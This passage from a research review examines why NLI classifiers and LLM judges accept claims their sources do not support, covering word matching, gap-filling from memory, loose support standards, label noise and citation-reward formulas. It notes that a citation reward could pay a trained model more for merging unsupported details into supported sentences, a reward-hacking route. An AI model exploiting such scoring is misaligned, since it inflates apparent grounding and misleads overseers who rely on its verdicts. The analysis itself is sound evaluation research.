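In the first three cases, the statement repeats part of the premise but leaves out the word that makes it uncertain ("accused", "said", "anticipated"). HANS contains a similar template, in which "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" doesn't entail "The lawyer saw the banker", and the 2019 BERT got only 22% of those pairs right. "Bar is at" is the most direct evidence for word matching, because the fragment has no complete meaning that the premise could support. De Santis and colleagues warn that errors could compound in a pipeline, because a bad extraction step produces fragments that the classifier then accepts. The same could happen after claim splitting.

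These examples illustrate the shortcut but are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose them from cases where people and the classifier disagreed, and didn't vary the number of shared words to see whether the verdict changed. MNLI also contains few sentences as broken as "Bar is at", so the classifier's answer there may be close to arbitrary. The language models that extracted the statements also treated the girl's theft and Robin's love of the outfit as facts, so these mistakes aren't limited to classifiers trained on NLI data.

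De Santis and colleagues grouped the wrong statements by dataset and by the language model that extracted them, and the averages varied widely between groups. The average entailment probability was 0.74 and 0.53 for the two GPT-4o mini groups, but 0.24 and 0.06 for the two Mistral Large 2 groups. In the last group, the classifier put 84% of the probability on contradiction. It also gave a high contradiction score to the true statement that Jesse had homework to do, although the source sentence began "Even though she had homework to do that night". With so few sentences, the group averages could easily change in a larger sample.

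### When the scoring rule creates the leniency

A system's scoring rule can make it wrongly return "supported" even when its classifier is right about the claim. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used a support score that compares entailment only with contradiction. They applied a threshold of 0.52 to both support and contradiction, so a score of 0.48 or less means "Contradict". The system can therefore return "Not Enough Evidence" only when the score falls between 0.48 and 0.52, however large the neutral probability is.

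For the clinical claim with 97% of its probability on neutral, the rule based a firm verdict on a tiny difference between entailment and contradiction. Entailment had about 1.65% and contradiction about 1.35%, which gave a score of 0.551 and the verdict "Support". Moving a tenth of a percentage point from entailment to contradiction would have lowered the score to just under 0.52 and changed the verdict to "Not Enough Evidence", which is correct. Moving a quarter of a point would have changed the verdict to "Contradict".

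Of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "Not Enough Evidence", 447 were wrongly labelled "Support", a false entailment rate of 44%, and 531 were wrongly labelled "Contradict". The three small language models that judged the same retrieved sentences had false entailment rates of 3% (Qwen3), 6% (Llama 3.1) and 17% (Mistral). At least 600 of the 978 mislabelled claims had almost all their probability on neutral, so a rule that picked the label with the highest total would have labelled them correctly.

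The rule produced more false contradictions than false support, so this error isn't a bias toward "supported". The error also made the system return "Not Enough Evidence" for a supported claim, because neutral had 96% of the probability and the support score was 0.517, just below the threshold. But many applications use only the "supported" verdicts and discard the rest, so the false contradictions do no harm there, while all 447 false acceptances are used.

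In the comparison with the language models, every "Not Enough Evidence" claim came from a clinical dataset and every contradicted claim from a different, scientific one, so some of the failure may be due to the clinical text. On the scientific dataset, the classifier's accuracy was 74%, close to the language models' 70% to 78%, which suggests the classifier itself was reasonably sound. However, every claim in that dataset was either supported or contradicted, so testing on it could not reveal the rule's main defect.

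### The best score over many passages

Another common rule accepts a claim if any one of several passages supports it. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried a version that takes the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability among five sentences. One passage can be enough to prove a claim, but each additional passage gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake.

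Suppose a claim is unsupported and the verifier wrongly accepts it on 3% of passages. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in n passages is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

This is about 14% for 5 passages, 46% for 20 (1 − 0.97²⁰), and 95% for 100. Keeping the overall rate at 3% with 20 passages would require an error rate of only 0.15% per passage.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the verifier compares the same claim with every passage. If it accepts each unsupported claim on either all 20 passages or none, the overall rate stays at 3%. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose the verifier accepts one in ten unsupported claims on 30% of passages and never accepts the other nine. The average is still 3% per passage, but the overall rate is about 10%, because the verifier is almost certain to accept each claim of the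 first kind on at least one of the 20 passages. The 46% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a prediction.

There is also reason to expect a rate above 3% on the passages that search systems retrieve. These systems select passages that resemble the claim, and a verifier that responds to shared words is most likely to make mistakes on such passages. A developer who measures the error rate on random passages will therefore underestimate the rate on retrieved ones.

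### Similar because supported, or supported because similar

Accurate claims usually reuse some of their source's words, so even a perfect verifier would accept similar claims more often than dissimilar ones. A correlation between similarity and "supported" verdicts therefore doesn't show that the verifier relies on similarity.

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. Three LLM judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title and description. The researchers separately measured noun overlap (the share of the claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in the video's text) and transcript similarity (which compares numerical representations of meaning).

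They fitted a statistical model for each of the three judges in each of three subject areas. In all nine models, claims with more noun overlap were less likely to get an "unsupported" verdict. With the other measures held constant, going from no overlap to complete overlap cut the odds of that verdict by a factor of 5 to 21. Transcript similarity was even more strongly associated with the verdict.

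Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello take this to mean that Gemini is more likely to write something unsupported when it departs from what a video says. That is plausible, and they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. But the same numbers would appear if the judges were accepting claims because of the shared words. The judges didn't receive the overlap measurements, but they did read the words, so withholding the measurements doesn't rule out this explanation.

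Two other results favour the first reading. A human annotator judged 46 of 101 sampled claims unsupported. Gemini 3 Flash accepted none of those 46, GPT-5.2 accepted one and Grok 4.1 Fast accepted seven. Similarity between a claim and the video's title was also only weakly and inconsistently associated with the verdicts. If a judge accepted anything on the right topic, similarity to the title should have affected its verdicts too, although the transcript measure may already have captured most of that effect. But the human check didn't focus on unsupported claims that share most of their words with the video, which are the most informative ones.

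A better test varies support and wording separately. The invented trial from earlier, in which a drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg over 12 weeks, gives one claim for each combination.

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The drug lowered systolic blood pressure in a trial of 240 adults. | Over about three months, the medicine brought the upper reading down. |
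| Unsupported | The drug lowered diastolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg. | The medicine makes strokes less likely. |

A verifier that responds to support accepts the pairs in the top row, while one that responds to shared words accepts those in the left column. HANS covers only the left column, but it can still distinguish the two kinds of verifier, because shared words can't explain any difference in how often a verifier accepts the entailed and non-entailed pairs. This makes HANS better evidence than the audit.

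The opposite approach keeps support the same and changes the wording. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, which lowers the share of words in common without changing the correct label. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. Part of the drop could be due to the word "not", which NLI models tend to associate with contradiction. When they instead added phrases such as "red is red" five times to the premise, it still contained every word it had shared with the hypothesis, yet accuracy fell to 67%. GPT-4 was therefore sensitive to irrelevant wording in ways that word overlap doesn't explain. These accuracy figures don't show whether it became more lenient.

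On Demir and Canbaz's court-decision benchmark, newer language models were correct on 97% of claims with a changed condition, which reuse almost all of the decision's vocabulary, but on only 72% of claims with an invented precedent, which introduce a case name that appears nowhere in the decision. This is some evidence against word matching, since a verifier that counted shared words would have done worse on the changed conditions. However, the models' lower score on claims that credited the majority's words to a dissent (86%) does fit word matching.

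Matching by topic is harder to rule out than matching by words. An invented precedent fits the subject of the decision and nothing in the text contradicts it, so a model that checked only for relevance and conflict would accept it. In reinforcement learning, a verifier of that kind could reward an answer that addresses the subject of a criterion but doesn't meet the criterion. But the same errors would appear if the model understood the decision and filled in the missing precedent based on what courts usually cite, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

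## The view that language-model judges fill the gaps themselves

Another explanation is that an LLM judge accepts a near-miss claim because it fills in the missing part itself. In the blood-pressure example, the judge could recall the link to strokes from its training and infer that the participants had high blood pressure. It can interpret the passage correctly and still give the wrong verdict, because it assesses whether the claim is likely to be true instead of whether the passage establishes it.

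### Conclusions that models already held true

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested the effect of memory on three older models. Each test item paired a premise, such as "India exports tons of rice", with a hypothesis about the same two things, such as "India exports rice". They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it the premise. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which no longer establishes the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

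After this change, almost every "entailment" verdict was an error. The models were about twice as likely to make that error when they already judged the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). Word overlap doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the premise and hypothesis share both names in every pair.

The comparison is imperfect because the hypotheses a model labeled true were different sentences from the ones it didn't. McKenna and colleagues also found, by checking manually, that 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis. If broad, well-known statements were more likely to follow from a random premise, that would explain part of the difference.

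A second experiment changed the names instead. "India exports tons of rice" became "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith", and the hypothesis changed to match. The entailment still holds, but a model is unlikely to have read either new statement. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the valid entailments with the original names, 67% with rare names and 55% with common ones. When it did answer "entailment", it was right at least as often as before, so it hadn't simply become worse at the task. Apparently, it had also been using familiar facts to reach many of its correct verdicts. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

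Models bring word-frequency patterns from their training as well as remembered facts. McKenna and colleagues found that the models also favoured "entailment" when the hypothesis used more common wording than the premise. This often gives the right answer, because a specific word such as "sprint" is usually rarer than the general word it entails, "run". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports the same bias in later models and finds that fine-tuning on NLI data strengthens it.

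### Newer judges and false reference answers

In the closest recent retest, *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 LLM judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type. In one question about a goalkeeper, "Gianluigi Buffon" became "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer. Each reference, true or false, came with one candidate that matched it and one that didn't, and people checked the labels.

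The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent on science questions (SciQ) and on questions that mostly ask who did something (PopQA).

| Judge | SciQ, true reference | SciQ, false reference | PopQA, true reference | PopQA, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 99.2 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.0 | 70.9 |
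| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

The largest losses came from judges rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. These rejections are the opposite of lenient verdicts, and word matching does not easily explain them either, because the candidates gave the same answer as the reference.

But the totals show that some judges were also lenient. Half the candidates matched the reference, so accuracy is the average of two rates:

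accuracy = ½ × (share of matching candidates accepted + share of non-matching candidates rejected)

With false references, Llama's accuracy on the science questions was 36.2%, so the share of matching candidates it accepted and the share of non-matching candidates it rejected add up to 72.4%. It therefore rejected at most 72.4% of the non-matching candidates, which were true, and accepted at least 27.6% of them. With true references, the non-matching candidates were false, and the same calculation shows that Llama accepted at most 8% of them. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures are at least 30% and at most 15%. Both judges accepted non-matching candidates more often when those candidates were true.

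Lee and colleagues also tried false references that agreed with the judge's own answer to the question. Accuracy barely fell, which suggests that the conflict with the judge's memory caused the errors, rather than the falsehood of the reference. However, a judge may reasonably treat an absurd reference as a likely mistake in the data, and it does so less often with an ordinary source.

GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, so the effect isn't inevitable. The task is easy, though, because the reference is a single name or term. It may be harder for a judge to avoid relying on memory when it has to search a long document and conclude that something isn't there.

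*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which bears on memory less directly, asked models to judge real-world claims without any evidence. When the researchers hid the names in the claims, the share of true claims that a model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Hiding names also removes information, which could explain part of the fall, but a control model moved in the opposite direction. This fits McKenna and colleagues' finding that names help models to recall facts.

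*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten models on questions that put a factual or false claim after a verb such as "suppose". The models did better on the factual claims. Telling them not to check facts improved their accuracy on the false ones, whereas an instruction did not help in 2023. Models can evidently check a claim against memory when the task doesn't call for it, but none of these questions asked whether a source supported a claim.

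### A traffic offence known only by its number

The court-decision benchmark provides a clear example of gap-filling. Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of their seven models got wrong. Some contained very small changes, such as one name swapped for another. But they also found that the models repeatedly accepted claims that were legally accurate but that the decision didn't support.

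In one example, a court decision upheld a finding that the defendant had violated section 600 (2) (a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The decision cites the section by number but doesn't describe the offence. The claim described the case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is the offence the section covers. The benchmark's label is "not found", but the models often answered "supported".

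The words that describe the offence appear nowhere in the decision, so word overlap can't plausibly explain this error. The models must have known what the section prohibits. Demir and Canbaz call this "knowledge leakage" and count it as a failure, because the task requires the decision's text to support the claim. A lawyer might well disagree, since citing a statute is a normal way to identify an offence. So the example is good evidence of how the models reached the verdict, but weaker evidence that the verdict was wrong.

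It also isn't clear how many errors have this cause, because Demir and Canbaz don't report how many of the 27 claims fit the pattern. Those claims account for 170 wrong verdicts, while the models accepted not-found claims about 915 times across the whole benchmark. Even if all 170 errors had this cause, they would be less than a fifth of the total. The hardest claims are also an unusual sample, because legal knowledge common to most models will tend to mislead most of them at once.

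Memory is a poor explanation for models accepting the invented precedents in the same benchmark, because a model that remembered the decision would have had a reason to reject them. If models filled that gap, they did so by inference.

### One-sided verdicts on two-sided evidence

Other findings suggest that judges can interpret the evidence correctly and still return a verdict it doesn't justify. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave LLM judges 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by annotators. AVeriTeC labels 150 of these claims as having conflicting evidence, 35 as having too little evidence, 50 as supported and 50 as refuted. One claim with conflicting evidence is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for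 long periods.

The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The instructions pushed them toward "conflicting" by listing four situations in which to prefer it, telling them not to turn such a case into a refutation, and giving three worked examples that all ended in that answer.

All four judges still gave one-sided verdicts ("supports" or "refutes") on many of the claims labelled conflicting. In a second experiment, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with access to that list. The last column shows how many one-sided verdicts in that experiment went against evidence the judge had listed.

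| Judge | One-sided verdicts, conflicting evidence | One-sided verdicts, insufficient evidence | Opposing evidence on the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 13 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 27 of 58 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had therefore listed evidence for the other side in about two-thirds of these cases, typically two items. Writing the list first reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts from 29% to 18%, but it also raised the model's rate of "conflicting" verdicts on claims with one-sided evidence from 9% to 20%.

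Xu also asked the judges, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both quoted passages from each side. When their one-sided verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Xu drew no conclusion about the other two judges because, when asked this question, they often missed conflicts they had reported earlier.

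This is good evidence that these two judges didn't simply misread the text they were given. However, the test used conflicting evidence rather than missing evidence, so the judges had both sides in front of them and no gap to fill from memory. The claims with insufficient evidence are closer to near misses, but there are only 35 of them, so each percentage in that column represents three to ten verdicts. The one-sided verdicts also include refutations, as in the hypoxia case, so none of these figures is a false entailment rate.

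Xu doesn't claim to explain the behaviour. The model could be judging well-known claims from memory, or it could have a general tendency to give a verdict rather than leave a question open. Common training and testing methods may contribute to that tendency by rewarding guessing, since they give an admission of uncertainty no more credit than a wrong answer.

The labels are a more serious limitation. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims under a written guide and agreed on only ten. One thought three claims should keep the "conflicting" label and the other chose two, with none in common. Xu didn't complete the full review and treats all the rates as agreement with the dataset's labels, not as confirmed mistakes. The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. When the prompt only named the four labels and briefly explained each, one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims rose to 59–64%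 for every judge.

### Filling gaps about people who don't exist

A judge can't rely on remembered facts about invented people, so stories about them isolate inference. De Santis and colleagues tested a classifier and also compared how readily people and the two language models rejected the models' own statements about everyday scenes.

On 15 scenes involving social situations, both models were stricter than people. Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5% of its own statements as wrong, while people rejected 7%. On 15 shorter and more factual scenes, the difference was not statistically significant. These results count against the idea that language models generally infer more than readers do, but the sample is small, the models are old, and each model was checking its own conclusions. A judge that is stricter than ordinary readers can still be lenient by a standard that requires the text to establish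 everything.

### Separating truth from wording

The word-overlap view and the gap-filling view predict different mistakes. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) gives a testable version of the first prediction, that a language model will lean toward "entailment" when more than 80% of the words overlap, whatever the correct label. The gap-filling view predicts errors on claims that the model already treats as true, whatever their wording. It relies on a distinction that *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting unsupported output, also makes: a claim can be true but unsupported by the source, or supported but false.

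A two-by-two test would use four unsupported claims and vary their truth and wording separately. The earlier passage about a drug that lowered adults' systolic blood pressure does not establish whether any of them is true.

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| True | In adults, systolic blood pressure is higher than diastolic blood pressure. | Hypertension makes strokes more likely. |
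| False | In adults, diastolic blood pressure is higher than systolic blood pressure. | Hypertension makes strokes less likely. |

The correct verdict is "not enough evidence" every time. A judge that fills gaps from memory will tend to accept the top row, and one that matches words will tend to accept the left column. If a and b are the acceptance rates in the top row, from left to right, and c and d are those in the bottom row, then

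effect of truth = ½ × [(a − c) + (b − d)]

effect of shared words = ½ × [(a − b) + (c − d)]

Suppose a judge accepts 40% and 30% of the claims in the top row and 10% and 4% in the bottom row. On average, truth then raises acceptance by 28 percentage points and shared words raise it by 8. Both effects can be present in the same judge, so the test measures the size of each.

For this test, researchers should ask each model about the claims without the passage, as McKenna and colleagues did, to find out which ones it already labels true, since it can supply only those. People should also confirm that the passage doesn't support the claims. Adding plausible claims about invented people or drugs would help to separate memory from inference, since a model can't have memorized facts about them.

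None of the studies described here runs the whole test. McKenna and colleagues nearly cover the left column, because their pairs always share names and differ in whether the model treated the hypothesis as true. Lee and colleagues vary truth separately from whether the candidate agrees with the reference, and their results for Llama and Qwen show that truth affects which answers are wrongly accepted. But they didn't vary how many words those answers shared with the reference. The traffic-law claim belongs in the top right cell, where only the gap-filling view predicts an error, but it is a single example with a debatable label.

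*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries written by language models, could supply more claims for the test. It separates "benign" additions, those supported by world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning, from additions that are neither in the passage nor factual. Researchers could compare how often judges accept each kind at similar levels of word overlap. They would first have to remove the benign additions that follow logically from the passage, because accepting those may not be an error.

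## The view that the standard of support is itself loose

A third explanation is that many of these verdicts count as errors only because the researcher scores them by a stricter standard than the one in the verifier's instructions, or the one most readers use. In the blood-pressure example, the passage never states that the adults in the trial had high blood pressure, but most readers would assume it. Whether a verifier is wrong to accept the claim depends on what "support" means, and researchers have disagreed about that since the early years of the task.

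### What a typical reader would infer

The field started with a looser standard than the strict reading, under which the source must establish everything in the claim. NLI grew out of a series of competitions in recognising "textual entailment" that began in 2005. For the first competition, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, defined a text T as entailing a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". They called the definition somewhat informal and wrote that it assumes a common human understanding of language. The guidelines for a later round, NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), still described it as the standard definition and added that it assumes background knowledge.

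By this definition, the passage probably does entail that the participants had high blood pressure. It is less clear whether the passage entails that high systolic pressure raises the risk of stroke. A reader would think that claim most likely true, but not because of anything in the passage. The definition requires the reader to infer the claim from the text, but an annotator who already knows the medical fact can't easily tell whether they inferred it or already believed it. Some of what looks like gap-filling by a language model is therefore part of the task as Dagan and colleagues defined it. The New York claim, which named a traffic offence when the decision gave only the section number, is disputable for the same reason.

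A standard based on likelihood also behaves differently when an answer contains many claims. Suppose "most likely true" means a probability of at least 90%, and an answer makes ten independent claims that each just reach it. Every claim passes, but the probability that all ten are true is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Under the strict reading, an answer made up of ten supported claims is always supported. But a developer who uses the looser reading can split an answer into atomic facts, get a correct verdict on each one, and still accept an answer that probably contains an error.

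Linguists soon objected to the definition. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, argued that the inferences people draw from a text fall into a few well-defined kinds. Some follow strictly from the words. Others are presuppositions, as when "The doctor stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke. Others depend on what a cooperative speaker would mean, as when "Some patients improved" suggests that not all did. Inferences from general world knowledge were a further kind, with much less clear limits. They found examples in the competition's data that fitted none of these kinds, and proposed adding examples that did.

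Defenders of the reader-based definition replied that such boundaries are hard to draw and that practical systems need all of these inferences. Someone who asks whether a company has a new chief executive wants the system to use any article from which an ordinary reader would conclude that it does. Annotators can also apply the definition without training in linguistics, which matters when a dataset needs hundreds of thousands of labels.

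A problem with this definition is that if most people misread a sentence, their misreading becomes the correct answer. The crowdworkers who judged the HANS sentences were wrong about a quarter of the time, and on any pair that most of them got wrong, the definition would count their answer as correct over the linguists'. One fix is to count only inferences that a reader would be justified in drawing, but then somebody has to decide what justifies an inference, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

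The later datasets didn't settle the standard of support either. Bowman and colleagues told their annotators to use world knowledge, while Thorne and colleagues told theirs not to. A classifier trained on the first kind of label and tested on the second will be marked wrong for some judgments that were correct under its training labels.

### Labels that did not survive a second reading

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often benchmark labels are disputable in this way. They examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, with about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They had already discarded claims that nobody could check as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it isn't clear what "this" refers to. That filter alone removed about 42% of the examples they had collected.

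Four language models then gave and explained a verdict on each remaining example. For about 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label. Three LLM judges reviewed the explanations, one for completeness, one for logic and one for whether each step was sound. All three approved the explanation in 344 cases, and two of the researchers then independently read each of these.

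They concluded that 117 of the examples, just under 7% of the set, were mislabeled and another 159, or 9.1%, were ambiguous. Only 68 were clear errors by the model. So when a model disagreed with the benchmark and gave reasons that passed the review, it was plainly wrong in one case out of five.

The two readers often disagreed as well. Their initial agreement was 52.4%, and the team went back over 171 cases to make sure that the disagreements weren't slips. The ambiguous examples fell into these groups:

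| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name and the document gives only part of it. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key word or phrase has more than one reasonable meaning. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | One text has "United" and the other has "Red Devils", both names for the football club Manchester United. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. |
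| Other | 2.5% | |

In the contextual and knowledge groups, which make up 58% of the total, the reader usually has to supply something the document leaves out. This suggests that the gap-filling view and the loose-standard view often describe the same verdicts, though the first concerns how the verifier reached them and the second whether they were wrong.

The corrections also went mostly in one direction. The set began with about 870 examples of each label and ended with 897 supported and 693 unsupported, so at least a fifth of the "unsupported" labels turned out to be wrong or ambiguous. For summaries of CNN news articles, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. A verifier that accepted every claim whose "unsupported" label the researchers withdrew, and correctly rejected all the others, would have a false entailment rate of 20% or more on the original benchmark, entirely because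 of the labels. Many of the rates measured for near-miss claims are no higher than that.

This is the best evidence that the models are less lenient than they appear, but the method favoured the models. The researchers looked only at examples where a model had disagreed with the label and other models had approved its reasoning. They then read that reasoning before deciding, and a fluent argument can be persuasive. Thakur and colleagues, comparing GPT-4o with human judges, found much higher agreement when people saw the model's label first. On the other hand, the 9.1% is a minimum, because nobody reread the other four-fifths of the examples, so any annotator's mistake that all four models shared went uncorrected.

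Seo and colleagues also scored other verifiers against the original labels on the 159 ambiguous examples, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing would score roughly 50. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.7. Scores this far below chance mean that the models nearly always gave the opposite verdict to the annotators'. Selection explains part of this, since for each example at least one of the four original models had rejected the label. But o1 was not one of those four, so the models seem to share a reading of "support" that differs from the annotators'.

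The ambiguous and mislabelled examples also changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for fact verification, ranked second of nine on the original labels and fifth after the researchers corrected or removed these examples. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, while o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved eleven of the twelve language models tested. Seo and colleagues suspect that a written instruction alone can't convey how to treat all the edge cases. If they are right, some verdicts are lenient because nobody had fully explained the standard to the verifier.

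### How merging grades changes the result

Even when everyone agrees on how well each claim is supported, the result depends on how partial support is counted. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 language models answered 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They were given sections of official clinical guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. An LLM judge (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) then saw only the question, the claim and its quotations, and labelled the claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted.

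The table shows six of the models. The strict rate counts only full support, and the lenient rate also counts partial support. The middle column, calculated from the published totals, gives partial support half a point, as in the TREC competition. All three columns cover only claims with at least one accurate quotation.

| Model | Strict | Half credit | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 89.4% | 99.8% |
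| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.1% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 68.8% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.2% | 61.8% | 87.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8% | 66.6% | 99.4% |

Across all 14 models, the strict rate ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. Under the lenient rule, 11 of the 14 scored above 98%, and the 41-point gap between GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5 almost disappeared. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 under the strict rule but far worse under the other two. Haiku also attached accurate quotations to far fewer of its claims, so its percentages describe only part of its output. All three rules used the same verdicts from the judge and differed only in how they added them up.

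In a typical partly supported claim, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the advice, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. A clinician who needs to know when treatment starts would call this a failure, but one checking only whether the guideline recommends aspirin would not.

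The missing detail was often somewhere else in the guideline. For each model's partly supported claims, Zhang and colleagues had the LLM judge look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the model had read. For Claude Opus 5, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37.1%, when judged against its quotations alone, to 85.1%. So the verdict also depends on whether claims are checked against the quotations or the guidelines. The 85.1% figure may be somewhat too high, because an LLM judge can be too lenient when it looks for evidence to complete a claim.

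One result in this study counts against the idea that support is too vague to measure. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement was 0.853, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and each agreed with the judge about equally well (0.858 and 0.810). That is much higher than the agreement Seo and colleagues found, though the figures are not directly comparable because Seo and colleagues picked the most contentious cases and used a different measure. But people can apply a strict standard consistently when they have short quotations and clear definitions of each grade.

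Some evaluations use a much looser rule. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), a study of methods for locating evidence in documents with text and images, had three GPT-4o judges discuss each citation and then vote. A citation counted as supportive if it grounded at least one fact in the relevant part of the answer. By that rule, the blood-pressure passage supports the claim that the drug lowered systolic pressure by 8 mmHg and caused no serious side effects. So the method's support score of 74% on text questions can't be compared with GPT-5 mini's strict 79%, although a reader could easily take both for the share of supported claims.

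### Rewards that pay for partial support

Loose definitions of support matter more in a training reward, because the model learns from them. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for information and write long reports with citations. Part of the reward came from an LLM judge (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) that compared every cited statement with the text it cited.

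The judge's prompt defined a statement as fully supported when "most information" in it came from the cited text or was supported by it, though it added that the matching parts should be almost identical. A statement was partially supported when more than half of it had support but a small portion was missing from the cited text or contradicted it. These definitions overlap, so if the source supports three of a statement's four details, a judge could reasonably choose either grade. A judge that calls the statement fully supported is following the prompt, even though the strict reading would reject it.

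The grade gives the statement a recall score of 1, 0.5 or 0. A separate question gives it a precision score, which is 1 if the cited text contains some of the statement's key points and 0 if the text is almost unrelated. The two scores are then combined:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

For a partially supported statement with a relevant citation, this is

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

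| Statement | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partially supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, no support | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Factual but without a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No citation needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partial support therefore gets two-thirds of the full score, although its recall is only a half. The formula also gives a higher score when an unsupported detail is joined to a supported one than when each has its own sentence. Suppose a report says in one cited sentence that the drug lowered blood pressure, and in another that it caused no serious side effects. If the first scores 1 and the second 0, the average is 0.5. If the model joins them into one sentence, the score is 0.67 when the judge calls it partially supported, and 1 when the judge decides that most of the information is supported. Leaving out the claim about side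 effects also scores 1, so the model doesn't have to make unsupported claims to do well. These scores follow from the formula and don't show how the trained model actually writes.

The effect on the total reward is small. The average F1 makes up 60% of the citation score, with the rest for the form and placement of the citations, and the citation score makes up 20% of the total. F1 therefore accounts for only 12% of the total reward:

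0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Raising every statement in a report from partial to full support would add just 0.04 to a total that can reach 1. The term can still matter because GRPO compares answers within a group, so a small difference can determine which ones it favours when their other scores are nearly equal.

Half of the total comes from a separate judgment, with a stricter prompt, of whether the report meets criteria that Zhu and colleagues derived from source documents. For factual criteria, the judge must look for the specific, correct content required, and the prompt includes the instruction: "Do not reward merely mentioning related topics." It would therefore be unfair to call the reward as a whole loose. However, this judgment also gives partial credit. A report that leaves out one or more essential parts of a criterion can still get 2 out of 4. The judgment also measures whether the report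 contains the required information, not whether the sources support everything else in it, so checking the citations is left almost entirely to the looser prompt.

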